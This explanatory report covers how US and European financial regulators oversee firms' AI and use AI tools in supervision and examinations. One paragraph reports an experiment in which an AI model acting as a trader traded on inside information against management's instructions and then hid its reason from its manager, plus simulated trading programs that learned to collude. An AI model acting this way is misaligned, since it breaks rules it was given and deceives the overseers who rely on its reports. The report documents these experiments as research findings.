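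The case did not depend on whether the models counted as AI, and an adviser that uses a machine-learning model has the same duty to deal with a weakness its own staff have found. An employee caused the damage by altering what the software did, which complicates the usual worry that people defer too readily to software. Letting people override a model is useful only if the firm can see when they do so and check their reasons.

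### The rule that the SEC proposed and withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use "predictive data analytics" in their dealings with investors. The term covered roughly any method that predicts or steers investors' behaviour or investment outcomes. Firms would have had to look for conflicts in which the technology put their interests ahead of investors' and eliminate those conflicts or neutralise their effect. Telling investors about the conflict would not have been enough.

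An example helps to explain why the SEC wanted to go beyond disclosure. Imagine an app that ranks funds by the formula

score = client's expected return after fees + w × the firm's revenue from the fund

where w is the weight that the app gives to the firm's own income. Fund A should return 5.9% a year after fees and earns the firm nothing. Fund B should return 5.8% and earns the firm 0.3%. Fund B comes out on top whenever 5.8 + 0.3w > 5.9, which means whenever w is above one third. A client who puts $50,000 into B will end up with about $2,900 less after 20 years. She is unlikely to notice a difference of 0.1% a year, but if 100,000 clients follow the same ranking, they lose about $290 million between them. Nobody at the firm has to choose w deliberately either. A system trained to maximise revenue per customer could learn to rank funds as if w were high, and a sentence about conflicts on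 page 30 of a brochure would hardly help the client to correct for it.

Critics objected mainly to the proposal's breadth. Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the proposal covered even certain spreadsheets used in dealings with investors. A firm might have had to analyse and document conflicts for a simple retirement calculator, and some firms would probably have stopped offering such tools. Critics could also argue that existing duties forbid a broker or adviser from putting its own revenue first, whatever technology it uses.

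The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with other unfinished rules from the previous administration. According to Cahill, the SEC said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to regulate in this area again. The Congressional Research Service found in November 2026 that the SEC had still not issued any rule specifically about AI.

The objection about spreadsheets is fair against the 2023 text, but a narrower rule could have met it by covering only systems that learn from customers' behaviour or rank products that pay the firm differently. The argument that existing duties are enough is stronger on law than on enforcement. A firm that hides its own revenue as a factor in a ranking formula may well be breaking the rules already, but enforcement depends on someone finding the formula.

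### What SEC examiners check

With no special rule, examiners do much of that work. The SEC's Division of Examinations publishes its priorities every year. They are staff views with no legal force, as the disclaimer in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) states, but firms read them closely because they indicate what examiners will ask for.

Nicholson, in *SEC Division of Examinations Unveils 2026 Priorities*, describes three checks on AI. SEC examiners check whether a firm's claims about its AI are accurate and whether it has adequate policies for supervising AI in areas such as fraud prevention, anti-money-laundering work and trading. They also test whether automated advice matches the firm's disclosures and the investor's profile, particularly for retail and older investors.

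The check on claims targets "AI washing", in which a firm exaggerates its use of AI to attract clients or investors. The SEC has brought several enforcement actions over it. This is probably the easiest check to carry out, because an examiner can ask a firm that advertises AI stock-picking to show the system. Checking the advice takes more work. An examiner could feed invented clients into the system and change one answer at a time to see whether the portfolio responds sensibly. Even then, a portfolio can match a client's profile and still be bad for her, as with Ruth, whose 80% in shares was consistent with her score.

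The priorities for fiscal 2027, published on 23 October 2026, keep these checks. The National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine* reports that examiners will review how firms monitor the AI they use for several purposes, including compliance with Regulation Best Interest. Monitoring compliance AI matters because a broker may use one AI system to recommend products and another to check the recommendations. If both rely on the same wrong customer record, the check will miss the error. According to WilmerHale's *SEC 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026), examiners also want to understand how generative AI in firms' core functions influences outcomes, which suggests that they do not yet fully understand this. The division also plans to use more AI in its own work.

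### AI agents and the 5% figure

AI agents make supervision harder because they can act as well as propose. According to Debevoise, FINRA first discussed their risks in its annual oversight report of December 2025. FINRA returned to them in January 2026, and Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) summarises that later text. An agent may act without meaningful human validation or go beyond what the user authorised. A long series of steps can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. Agents may disclose confidential data as they move between systems, and a general-purpose agent may lack the financial knowledge a task requires. FINRA also warns that badly designed objectives could lead an agent to act against investors' interests.

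FINRA has not written new rules for agents. It holds that its existing rules apply to generative AI "just as they apply when firms use any other technology or tool", as quoted in Taft's *AI In The Crosshairs* (2026). It recommends testing generative AI and continuing to monitor its prompts and outputs. BLG's *FINRA's 2026 Report Addresses Emerging Trends And Current Practices* (2026) reports that FINRA also encourages firms to develop specific supervisory frameworks for agents. Besides a log of prompts and answers, the supervisor of an agent that rebalances accounts would need to know which records the agent opened, which orders it placed and whose permission it had for each.

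Few investment firms seem to have gone that far. In a speech on 1 October 2026, published as *Where AI risks meet* (2026), European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde said that 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. She also said that the share could rise, according to ECO's Portuguese news report *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026). The Brussels Times attributes the 5% to "a survey this year". Neither outlet names the survey or gives the number of firms that answered or their countries.

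The 5% figure is open to interpretation. If 200 managers had answered, 5% would be ten firms, and sampling error alone would put the true share anywhere between about 3% and 9%. "Semi-autonomous" could describe an agent that trades within tight limits or one that a manager checks once a week. The figure also measures the share of firms rather than of money, so a giant manager counts as much as a small one. But low autonomy is consistent with a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, which says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly.

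Lagarde also cited two experiments that show why firms might be cautious. In one, an AI model playing a trader at a fictitious investment firm traded on inside information, although it had been told that management disapproved, and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager. In the other, trading programs in a simulated market learned to collude without communicating. Both were simulations, and the Congressional Research Service notes that critics have disputed what research on collusion implies for real markets. If real trading programs did collude this way, compliance software that searches messages for signs of collusion would miss it. Programs could also move prices together without colluding, because many firms use similar models.

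The 5% covers asset managers but not individual investors who trade through agents on brokerage platforms. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members of Congress have asked whether current rules protect those investors. Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker makes a recommendation, so it may not apply if a customer's own agent picks a share and the broker only carries out the order.

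## How do the ECB and other bank supervisors use AI?

Bank supervisors work mostly from what banks send them, such as figures, board minutes, loan files and questionnaires. At the ECB, AI mainly helps staff read and compare this material. McCaul reported that by early 2024 the ECB had 14 applications and platforms, with more than 3,500 users at the ECB and the national authorities. That was about half of the 7,000 staff and managers in European banking supervision, according to *The use of AI technology for banking supervision* (Vero, 2024). Most public information about these tools comes from the ECB itself, which is a better source on what they do than on how well they work.

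### How the ECB reaches a decision

Each large bank has a Joint Supervisory Team, with staff from the ECB and the national authorities, as its main contact. The team plans the year's work, combines the results of inspections and special studies, and prepares decisions such as an order to hold more capital. The bank can usually comment on a draft decision before it becomes final. For the annual review, it now has four weeks to comment instead of two, according to the ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025).

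The draft then goes to the Supervisory Board, where ECB representatives sit with the national supervisors. The EU treaties reserve the ECB's final decisions for its Governing Council, which also sets interest rates. Under the 2013 regulation that created the system, the Board therefore submits a complete draft, and the Council has at most ten working days to object. If it does not object, the decision stands. This non-objection procedure spares the Council a second full review, but it also gives Council members little occasion to examine how the draft was prepared.

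More than half of all supervisory decisions don't reach the ECB's Supervisory Board. Since 2017 senior managers have been able to adopt certain decisions themselves if the case meets set criteria, and the ECB wants to extend this to some mergers and acquisitions. The ECB also uses a traffic-light system to sort licence applications and similar requests by risk and complexity, so that simple ones move faster. This sorting can be done without AI, but the file must be complete. If a tool overlooks a complicating fact in an application, the case may look simple, and a single manager may approve something that the Supervisory Board would have debated.

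### Where the tools come in

The main tools support different parts of this path:

| Tool | Where staff use it | What it does | What staff could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agora | Collecting data | Holds supervisory data on all banks in one database | A figure that answers a slightly different question |
| Delphi | Spotting risks early | Combines market indicators and news on one dashboard | Trouble that no price or article reflects yet |
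| Navi | Licences and acquisitions | Draws ownership and funding links as a network | Owners below the chosen filter |
| Athena | Inspections and analysis | Translates, searches and summarises documents | A page that the search did not retrieve |
| Heimdall | Approving bank managers | Translates questionnaires and flags possible issues | A passage without a flag |
| Medusa | Writing findings and measures | Searches and compares earlier cases | A new problem with no close precedent |
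| Single cockpit | The whole path | Puts applications, alerts and data on one screen | An alert far down the list |

It is sometimes hard to tell which functions already exist. In *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision*, Hoppe (May 2025) wrote that users could "chat" directly with the data in Agora. Five months later, Machado said that plain-language access was coming soon. The ECB's annual report for 2025 (ECB, 2026) then listed an assistant for data queries as available. The cockpit was still planned in 2025, but the programme of the ECB's *Supervision Innovators Conference 2026* (2026) included a session on it in September 2026.

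Inspectors keep considerable control over what Athena analyses. During an inspection, a bank may send hundreds of documents in its national language. Athena translates them into English, the inspector selects the relevant ones and enters a list of questions, and the software answers each question with its exact sources. The usefulness of the answers depends on the questions, however. An inspector who asks whether the bank has a plan for a cash shortage will learn that it has one, but might not learn that the only person who understands the plan has left the bank.

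Navi helps supervisors find out who is behind a prospective buyer of a stake in a bank. Staff can hide all owners below a chosen percentage to make the display readable. A 10% filter would match the stake at which EU law generally starts to require approval, but it would hide three cousins who each hold 9% through separate companies and 27% together. Navi can also run algorithms that look for hidden patterns, which might find the cousins if the data show that they are related.

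Hoppe also describes OSICredit, a less prominent tool for inspecting a bank's loans. A bank may have millions of mortgages, so inspectors open only a sample of the files, and machine learning can pick out files of particular interest. This is a good way to find bad loans but a poor way to estimate how many there are. If inspectors open the 400 worst-looking files and find problems in 100, this doesn't mean that a quarter of the bank's mortgages have problems. This method would also probably miss a loan that looks healthy because the borrower forged a payslip. Inspectors therefore also need some randomly chosen files.

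The choice of files will matter more as samples get smaller. Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova (2026) explain in *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations* that the ECB now gives inspectors guidance on sample sizes and lets them adjust the sample to the underlying risk. In several cases this can reduce how much data the ECB requests from a bank.

### One manager's file

When a bank wants to appoint a board member or fill certain other key posts, the ECB checks whether the candidate is suitable. These "fit and proper" assessments account for more than half of all ECB supervisory decisions. They cover the candidate's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest, available time and contribution to the board as a whole.

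Suppose a Portuguese bank proposes Jorge, a former leasing executive. The bank submits his questionnaire through an online portal. Heimdall translates it into English and compares the answers with evaluation criteria. It flags, for instance, that Jorge intends to stay on the board of a company that borrows from the bank.

Experts at the ECB and the Portuguese authority then assess Jorge. They can look up earlier assessments in Heimdall and compare the bank's board with those of similar banks. They might ask him to give up his other seat or to stay out of decisions on that company's loans. If the case meets the criteria for delegation, a senior manager adopts the decision. Otherwise, it goes through the Supervisory Board and the Governing Council. The bank learns the outcome and any conditions through the portal.

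As the ECB stresses, Heimdall decides nothing itself, but its flags can influence the expert who does. Jorge has also written, on page 14, that he left a leasing company "by mutual agreement" in 2019. The company collapsed four months later. If Heimdall's criteria look for convictions, fines and lawsuits, it will not flag this sentence. An expert who reads the whole questionnaire may wonder about the date and make a phone call, while one who reads only the flagged passages will deal with the conflict of interest, which is real but easy to fix, and approve him.

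The manager who signs will probably read the experts' assessment rather than the questionnaire, so the later stages are unlikely to catch the omission. Jorge's file will also join the archive of past assessments as a case without reputational concerns, and supervisors may later use it as a benchmark. By contrast, a flag on a harmless passage takes someone a few minutes to check.

This doesn't mean that supervisors would do better without Heimdall, because people overlook things too. Take 1,000 questionnaires, 50 of which contain a serious problem. Assume that experts reading on their own notice 80% of the problems and that the software flags 90%. Both rates are invented:

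| How staff work | Problems found | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything without software | 40 | 10 |
| Read only the flagged passages | 45 | 5 |
| Read everything, with flags | 49 | 1 |

With these numbers, even experts who rely entirely on the flags miss fewer problems than they would without software. If they read everything, they would find most of the rest but save much less time. So the ECB has to choose whether to use Heimdall mainly to save time or mainly to find more problems. The last row is optimistic because it assumes that people and software miss different things. Both could easily miss a vague sentence such as Jorge's.

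Having two authorities involved helps somewhat, because someone at the Portuguese authority can read the original and may know what happened to the leasing company. But if Jorge leaves the company out of his questionnaire, no reading tool will help, and supervisors would need an outside source, such as a company register.

### Comparing findings across banks

A finding is a shortcoming that supervisors identify at a bank, and a measure is what they tell the bank to do about it. *Trust is the infrastructure* (Donnery, 2026), a speech by an ECB representative on the Supervisory Board, put the average at around 100 open measures per large bank. Across about 110 banks, that is roughly 11,000 measures, too many for any inspector to remember.

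Medusa began as a narrower tool for drafting reports on banks' internal models and checking their consistency. By October 2025, Machado was describing it as a single place for work on findings and measures. According to newmoney's *Οι «κομάντος» της εποπτείας μπαίνουν στις τράπεζες*, a Greek news report, the ECB has now introduced an AI tool throughout European banking supervision for searching and comparing findings and measures from all banks. The tool also helps with quality checks and drafting findings. Another Greek report, Newsbeast's *Αλλάζει ο τρόπος που η ΕΚΤ ελέγχει τις τράπεζες*, describes Medusa in much the same way, so the tool is probably Medusa.

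The argument for it is that fairness requires treating two banks with the same weakness the same way, even if one inspection team is stricter than the other. A team that usually treats a certain weakness as trivial can now see that most other teams consider it more serious.

However, comparing a finding with earlier ones can lead supervisors to follow the wrong precedent, and this has mattered more since July 2025. The ECB grades findings from F1, the mildest, to F4. For F3 and F4, supervisors review the bank's plan and check the evidence that it has fixed the problem. For F1 and F2, the bank now certifies the fix itself and keeps the evidence for five years, and supervisors only check samples. Donnery estimates that this lighter procedure can cover 35–40% of the issues that supervisors regularly identify.

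Suppose inspectors find that a bank's board gets no regular reports on the bank's outsourced IT services. The software brings up 12 similar findings, ten of them graded F2, and the inspectors choose F2 as well. But the other banks had outsourced their holiday planning, while this one relies on a small supplier for its entire payment system. If the finding is graded F2, supervisors may well never check whether the board has started getting the reports. The new F2 also goes into the database, so the next team will find that 11 of 13 similar cases have that grade. Inspectors could avoid some of this by choosing a grade before they see the comparison.

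### What has the ECB measured?

Machado considers depth the largest benefit of AI, because it lets supervisors read more and connect more sources. He also expects greater consistency, as long as staff put the same question to the same data and can trace the answer. Time savings are real in his account but less important. Even so, the clearest figures that the ECB has published are about time:

| Average | Before | After | What else changed |
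|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a fit-and-proper assessment | 109 days in 2023 | 97 days in 2024 | A fast-track procedure for decisions |
| Time from the start of an on-site investigation to the final report | 33 weeks in 2025 | 29 weeks in 2026 | Limits on intense investigations and simpler internal processes |

Hoppe says that Heimdall contributed to the 12-day reduction. In its later report on streamlining, the ECB credits digital tools and the fast-track procedure together. The timing is consistent with an effect of Heimdall, which went live in June 2022, according to the ECB's *Suptech* (2023), but was not widely used until late 2023. The fast track could also explain the whole change. If it shortened 30% of cases by 40 days each and nothing else changed, the average would fall by 12 days. The ECB could separate the two effects by publishing the times for cases that did not use the fast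 track.

AI's contribution to the faster investigations is even less clear. Mercier and colleagues list new technology as one reform among several, and the 2026 figure covers only part of the year. The ECB also now reserves intense investigations for broad reviews and for more material and complex risks, which can lower the average duration even if every type of investigation takes as long as before. Reports have also become 20% shorter, which is good for readers if inspectors cut padding but bad if they cut reservations about the evidence.

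Hoppe also reports that software robots complete some tasks up to 15 times faster than people. There are over a hundred of these robots, and one helps calculate the extra capital that the ECB advises banks to hold. But 15 is a maximum rather than an average, and such robots typically follow fixed instructions, so we can learn little about AI from the figure.

None of these numbers measures whether supervisors find more problems or treat similar banks more alike. More generally, Claudia Buch called tracking the ECB's own efficiency and effectiveness "far from easy" in a December 2025 speech that the BIS republished. Consistency might be the easiest of the claimed benefits to test. The ECB could give the same file to two teams that use the tools and two that do not, and see which pair agrees more. To test depth, it could run Heimdall on old questionnaires from managers who later turned out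 to be unsuitable.

There are few outside accounts. *AI Principles*, from the newsletter ecbwatch, reports that banks privately complain about mistakes, glitchy interfaces and slow decisions. These complaints are anonymous and concern the ECB's digital systems in general, so they are not evidence against any particular AI tool, but they suggest that banks notice the improvements less than the ECB does.

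### The risks that the ECB names

Machado listed five risks of using AI in supervision and what the ECB does about each. Vero's slides from a year earlier add some technical safeguards:

| Risk | What the ECB does | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | Ties answers to authoritative sources, tests tools before release and gives staff ready-made prompts | Checking sources uses up time that the tool saved |
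| Deskilling | Trains staff, gives them safe places to experiment and encourages them to challenge each other | People can become good at using AI and still get out of practice without it |
| Opacity | Requires the reasoning behind every flag or draft paragraph to be available | A language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer |
| Cyber risk | Runs language models in an environment it controls, monitors attacks and does not let outside providers train on its data | A database with confidential data on every large bank is an attractive target |
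| AI reading AI, when a bank's AI writes what the ECB's AI reviews | Samples raw data, compares banks' accounts with independent indicators and questions anything that looks too neat | All three checks need people with time to do them |

The ECB also requires an internal risk assessment for every AI use, including prototypes. These assessments may not reveal much. According to Vero's slides, the internal committee that approved generative AI in 2024 found "no new risks or root causes". The committee may only have meant that errors and data leaks were already in the ECB's risk register. But an AI summary that leaves out a bank's main weakness differs from an ordinary computer fault, because the system appears to work normally. If both are listed in the register as the same kind of risk, the ECB could easily choose the wrong checks.

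The ECB had trained more than 3,500 people by November 2024 and has since expanded its AI courses for supervisors, developers and managers. Courses can teach staff that language models sometimes produce false information, but they are less likely to preserve the ability to read a 300-page loan portfolio review without a summary, because that takes regular practice.

Bias is missing from Machado's list. ecbwatch also noticed this and suggested that bias may not be relevant to the ECB's tools. That may be right for a database of capital ratios, but it seems wrong for Heimdall, which processes information about individuals in many languages. If the software handles Lithuanian less well than German, Lithuanian candidates will get more needless questions or less scrutiny, depending on the kind of error. The ECB could check this fairly easily by comparing how often supervisors dismiss flags in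 each language, and by having someone read a sample of unflagged questionnaires in the original language.

### AI agents and other supervisors

In Vero's slides from 2024, generative AI would help supervisors draft texts, make suggestions and assist with analysis, while supervisors would review the work and make the final decisions. By the end of 2025 the ECB had assistants for data queries and document reviews and was developing more. At its conference in September 2026, it presented Athena's assistants as "purpose-built agents for every supervisory task".

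That is the title of a conference session, and "agent" may mean little more than a chatbot with one job. But if these are full agents, supervisors will have less control over the preparation. With the earlier version of Athena, an inspector picked the documents and wrote the questions. An agent could do both and then write the review. The inspector would still approve the result, so the ECB could truthfully say that a person was involved, but unless the agent kept a record, she wouldn't know which documents it had considered but not used.

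Other European authorities presented similar tools at the conference. The Central Bank of Ireland has Bank Chat, which gives staff access to internal knowledge, and the French supervisor has Nexus, which draws financial connections much as Navi does. The Finnish supervisor presented Regulatory Helper, an "agentic tool" for navigating regulation. Austria's central bank uses an AI tool called Comoto to speed up the work of committees. Comoto seems to bring AI closest to the decision, since committees often make decisions or prepare them for others. The conference programme includes only what authorities chose to present, so it is not evidence of how common such tools are or how much staff use them.

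The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which is both central bank and financial supervisor, has a head of suptech, Yaw Tan. He was due to speak at the conference about how organisations adapt when AI moves beyond isolated uses. The topic suggests, though only weakly, that the authority has moved beyond a few pilot projects.

Recent reporting on the American and British authorities covers banks' use of AI rather than the authorities' own. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have been questioning banks about AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). They want to know what limits banks set for agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, whether the bank can trace an agent's decisions afterwards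 and how it would shut one down. The Bank of England and the ECB have been pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the three US authorities declined to comment.

The American questions would apply equally to supervisors' own agents. An agent that reviews inspection documents for the ECB needs access to confidential files from several banks, and its mistakes could end up in a legally binding decision. The bank concerned has a right to the reasons for that decision. If the agent dismissed a document that supported the bank's case, the inspector would have to know this to give those reasons honestly.

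## How do the SEC and other market regulators use AI to choose whom to examine?

Software at the SEC helps staff choose which files to open as well as read them, whereas the ECB's tools mostly help with files that staff would open anyway. The agency receives more than 4,500 filings a day on over 400 different forms, according to *AI-Ready Data at Scale*, a set of slides by SEC staff member Gerig. If each filing took an hour to read, reading them all would occupy more than 560 people full time.

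The SEC also lost about a fifth of its workforce within a year, according to Covington's *SEC Focused on Fraud as Actions Markedly Declined in 2025* (2025), a law firm's analysis. Enforcement activity fell to its lowest level in ten years, with 313 stand-alone actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Covington attributes part of the decline to the new leadership's different strategy, so the figures don't reveal much about the SEC's software. But with fewer staff, the choice of which firms to examine first matters more.

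### From counting words to ranking advisers

The SEC's first experiments with analyzing text were simple. Bauguess (2017), in *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks*, a speech he gave as the SEC's acting chief economist, describes one from the years after the financial crisis. Staff counted the companies whose filings mentioned credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, to see whether the filings could have helped them foresee the crisis. Three banks mentioned the contracts in 1998 and more than 100 companies had done so by 2004, but the big increase came only in 2009. Even if it had come earlier, it would have helped only if somebody had known to search for those words.

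Staff then turned to topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together, without being given topics in advance. By 2017 it was part of a two-stage model for investment advisers. The first stage looks for filings whose topics or tone differ from the rest, and measures tone by counting negative financial terms. The second stage combines these results with the outcomes of past examinations to predict which advisers carry unusual risks.

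*Government by Algorithm* (2020), a study of AI in US federal agencies, describes what is probably a later version, the Form ADV Fraud Predictor. Form ADV is the filing in which advisers describe their owners, clients, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history. SEC staff trained the model on advisers whom the agency had referred to its enforcement arm. It sorts current advisers into high, medium and low priority, and roughly indicates which features mattered most. Investigators had asked for such explanations because they cannot tell from a score alone where to start.

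Tone is hard to interpret as a signal, because an adviser who writes frankly about losses and lawsuits will use more negative words than one who hides them. Similarly, Bauguess mentions research by SEC staff finding that listed companies later charged over their financial reporting had written less than others about their performance. A model that looks for unusual filings can in principle detect such a gap, whereas a simple count of negative words would make the filing look less risky.

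Another tool, the Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment, shows SEC staff about 200 measures for each of the more than 7,000 companies that file financial statements with the agency. It includes a machine-learning model that looks for signs of earnings management, in which a company shifts income or costs between periods to make its profits look better or steadier. The model is trained on past enforcement actions and cases in which companies had to correct their accounts. *Government by Algorithm* reports that staff say the model improves how they use their time, but gives no measurement of this.

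### Finding insider traders

Trading data exceed what people can read by even more. In 2017, one feed of options prices produced about two terabytes a day, which Bauguess equates to 500 million printed pages. The SEC built two tools to find people who trade on inside information, one for repeat offenders and one for first-time offenders.

ARTEMIS, the tool for repeat offenders, depends on people at several points. Language software first sorts the reports that companies must file after unscheduled events, such as a chief executive's dismissal or a court judgment, and picks out those that may deserve an investigation. An examiner reviews the results. If she suspects that somebody traded ahead of the news, staff ask brokers for "bluesheets", records of who traded the share during a chosen period. ARTEMIS then compares each trader's behaviour with their own history and with all the bluesheets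 the SEC has requested before, and marks the outliers. *Bloomberg Government's* commentary on why the SEC adopted AI still listed ARTEMIS among the agency's surveillance programs in January 2026.

ATLAS looks for first-time offenders, who have no history of suspicious trades. It models the trades of people who lost money, then checks whether the people who made money traded differently. The reasoning seems to be that those who lost money had no inside information, so their trades show what ordinary trading looks like.

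Suppose Dana usually buys $2,000 of shares at a time. Four days before a takeover, she puts $60,000 into options on a company she has never traded. Few people in the losing group do anything similar, so the model flags her. She may have a cousin at the company, or she may have believed a rumour that happened to be true. The model will probably miss an insider who buys $3,000 of a share he trades every month, because his trade looks like everyone else's. If a takeover falls through, the method also counts an insider who traded on it among the losers and uses his trade as an example of normal behaviour.

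These tools can find offenders. Bloomberg Law's *Goldman Banker Snared by AI as U.S. Government Embraces New Tech* (2019) reports that an SEC algorithm spotted suspicious trading by a former Goldman Sachs banker who was about to go to prison. But one successful case can't show how many cases of insider trading the algorithm missed or how many innocent traders it flagged.

### What is a flag worth?

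A model that seems accurate can still flag mostly innocent firms. Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 firms, of which 100 are committing serious violations, and its model flags 80% of the violators and 5% of the innocent firms. The model then flags 80 violators and 495 of the 9,900 innocent firms, so only 14% of the 575 flagged firms are violators. The other 20 violators are among the 9,425 firms without a flag.

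The general formula for precision is

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where r is the recall, b is the base rate (the share of all firms that are violators) and f is the share of innocent firms that the model flags. When violations are rare, the second term in the denominator dominates. For a flag to be right more often than wrong in this example, f would have to fall below about 0.8%.

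| Situation | Firms flagged | Violators among them | Precision | Violators missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 575 | 80 | 14% | 20 |
| The model flags only 1% of innocent firms | 179 | 80 | 45% | 20 |
| A stricter cut-off flags 1% of innocent firms but only 50% of violators | 149 | 50 | 34% | 50 |
| 500 firms are violators | 875 | 400 | 46% | 100 |
| 10 firms are violators | about 508 | 8 | 1.6% | 2 |

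Even a model that is wrong about 86% of the firms it flags can be very useful for planning examinations. If the regulator can examine 15% of firms a year, roughly the share of advisers the SEC examined in fiscal 2023, it has 1,500 examinations to allocate. Choosing firms at random would reach about 15 violators. Examining all 575 flagged firms and choosing the other 925 at random would reach about 82 violators.

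Bauguess reports that, in tests on past data, the SEC's own model was "five times better than random" at identifying language that could merit a referral to enforcement. If that means flagged filings merited a referral five times as often as randomly chosen ones, and if one filing in 100 merits a referral, then 95 of every 100 flags would be false alarms. The hypothetical model above does almost 14 times better than random. Bauguess didn't publish the base rate or the recall, so we can't tell from the SEC's figure how many violators the model missed. He acknowledged the false alarms and said that expert staff knew to examine the output critically.

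Charging a firm requires much stronger evidence than examining it. An unnecessary examination takes up an innocent firm's time and adds legal fees, but a charge can drive away its clients even if the firm later wins. The model's prediction also shows only that a firm resembles earlier violators, which is not evidence of what the firm did or intended.

On the same numbers, a flagged firm has a 14% chance of being a violator, so investigators still need strong evidence. Evidence that is twice as likely to turn up at a violator as at an innocent firm raises the chance only to 24%. To reach 95%, the evidence would have to be about 118 times as likely at a violator. A forged account statement might meet that standard, but a vague sentence in a brochure would not. The evidence also has to be new, because an examiner learns almost nothing more by reading an odd passage in a filing and finding it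 odd if the model flagged the firm for that passage.

Most of the 20 violators the model missed will probably stay hidden until a client complains or an employee reports them, because a firm that files much the same form every year will get much the same score. If the model's errors were independent from one year to the next, it would miss only about four of the 20 again the following year.

### How past examinations shape the next ranking

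A model trained on enforcement records partly learns where staff looked in the past. *Government by Algorithm* compares this to predictive policing, in which police use a model to decide where to send officers, the officers make arrests there, and the model, trained on those arrests, recommends sending more officers to the same neighbourhood.

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 small advisers and 1,000 large ones, with 20 violators in each group. Examiners visit 300 small firms and find six violators, then visit 100 large firms and find two. A model that counts every unexamined firm as compliant will estimate violation rates of 0.6% for small firms and 0.2% for large ones, making small firms appear three times as risky. If staff divide the next 400 examinations in the same proportion, they will find six and two violators again, and the model will appear to be right. If they examine only small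 firms instead, they will find eight violators there, and the large firms will appear to have none.

Comparing only the firms that staff examined would reveal the error here, because six out of 300 and two out of 100 are both 2%. In practice the error is harder to detect, because examiners don't choose firms at random within each group either. They may have picked the most suspicious large firms and the nearest small ones.

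ARTEMIS and ATLAS have a similar weakness. The SEC requests bluesheets only when staff already suspect something, so the tools compare suspicious groups of traders with each other and never with the market as a whole. Someone who trades aggressively before every announcement may therefore look fairly normal.

Offenders also change their methods. *Government by Algorithm* gives the example of tax shelters. Once the authorities learn to recognise one shelter, advisers design another, and a model trained on the first will detect the second only if the two are similar enough. The study recommends updating models with random samples that include harmless cases as well as violations.

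### FINRA and the British regulator

A more complete record of trading would solve part of the bluesheet problem. In 2016 the SEC approved a joint plan with FINRA and other self-regulatory bodies for a consolidated audit trail, a database meant to hold every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and options. A model can use such data to compare a suspicious trader with ordinary ones, but the trades still wouldn't be labeled by whether the trader had inside information.

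In the older process, SEC staff use clearing reports submitted to FINRA to find out which brokers traded a security. Both bodies bring charges against brokers who submit inaccurate or incomplete bluesheets. If a broker's records leave out an account, no ranking can include it. FINRA also uses AI to recognise patterns that may indicate fraud or misconduct, according to Saifr's *How AI helps regulators protect and inform investors*. Saifr is a vendor, and its description is too general to compare FINRA's models with the SEC's.

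The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began using machine learning around the same time as the SEC. Hunt (2017), then the FCA's head of behavioural economics and data science, said that machine learning was starting to affect the tools regulators use. That assessment is too old to show how the FCA ranks firms or trades today.

### What the SEC uses now

In March 2026 SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the agency wants AI tools to assess risks for potential examinations, detect possible fraud and rule violations, speed up the review of companies' disclosures, respond to public comments on proposed rules and evaluate risks to the market as a whole (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*). The first three uses affect which firms attract attention. He didn't say which tools were running and which were still in development.

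The SEC also publishes an annual inventory of its AI uses, as federal agencies must. One entry covers the review of public comment letters on proposed rules. According to Gerig, AI summarises the letters for staff. His diagram of an agent system for this task includes a researcher, a report generator, a supervisor and a reviewer, but it is unclear whether the last two are people or software. This tool affects how the SEC writes rules but has no obvious influence on whom the agency examines.

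An inventory of this kind is an incomplete guide to how a regulator chooses firms, because the regulator may use models that aren't on the list. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office, lets agencies report certain widely used commercial tools in consolidated form. If an examiner asks a general-purpose chatbot to summarise an adviser's filing, that use may therefore not be listed separately. The SEC also planned to let its divisions propose withholding uses from the public where disclosure would conflict with law or government policy. Secrecy can be justified, because an adviser who knew which phrases raised the score could avoid them.

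A tool's inclusion in an inventory doesn't prove that it influences decisions either. Most of the uses in the 2025 federal inventories were still in pilots or earlier stages, according to FedScoop. NASA's count rose by about 2,260% to 425. A researcher who analysed the data thought the government-wide increase probably reflected both better reporting and new uses.

Generative AI could influence which firms a regulator examines, and its effect would be less visible than that of a ranking. In FedScoop's *Inside the SEC’s AI approach*, an interview from late 2024, David Bottom, then the SEC's AI chief, described pilots that summarise documents for the agency's lawyers. He expected internal searches to return a written answer instead of a list of links. A lawyer reading such an answer, like a banker reading a credit memo, may not notice what it leaves out, such as a complaint that would have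 made her open a case.

Bottom compared AI to map software, which people doubted when its coverage was poor and now rarely question. The comparison works only for errors that users notice. A driver directed down a dead end finds out within minutes, but an examiner may never find out that an AI tool led them to pass over a fraudulent adviser.

### What "sole basis" leaves open

Atkins said that algorithmic detection should not replace the judgement of commissioners and staff. He argued that an algorithm can find an anomaly but doesn't weigh credibility or assess intent. He also said that algorithmic detection cannot be "the sole basis of an SEC enforcement action". Bauguess had made this last point in almost the same words nine years earlier, in 2017, and had given witness testimony and documents as examples of the additional evidence needed. Both men were giving their own views, and neither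 speech created a rule.

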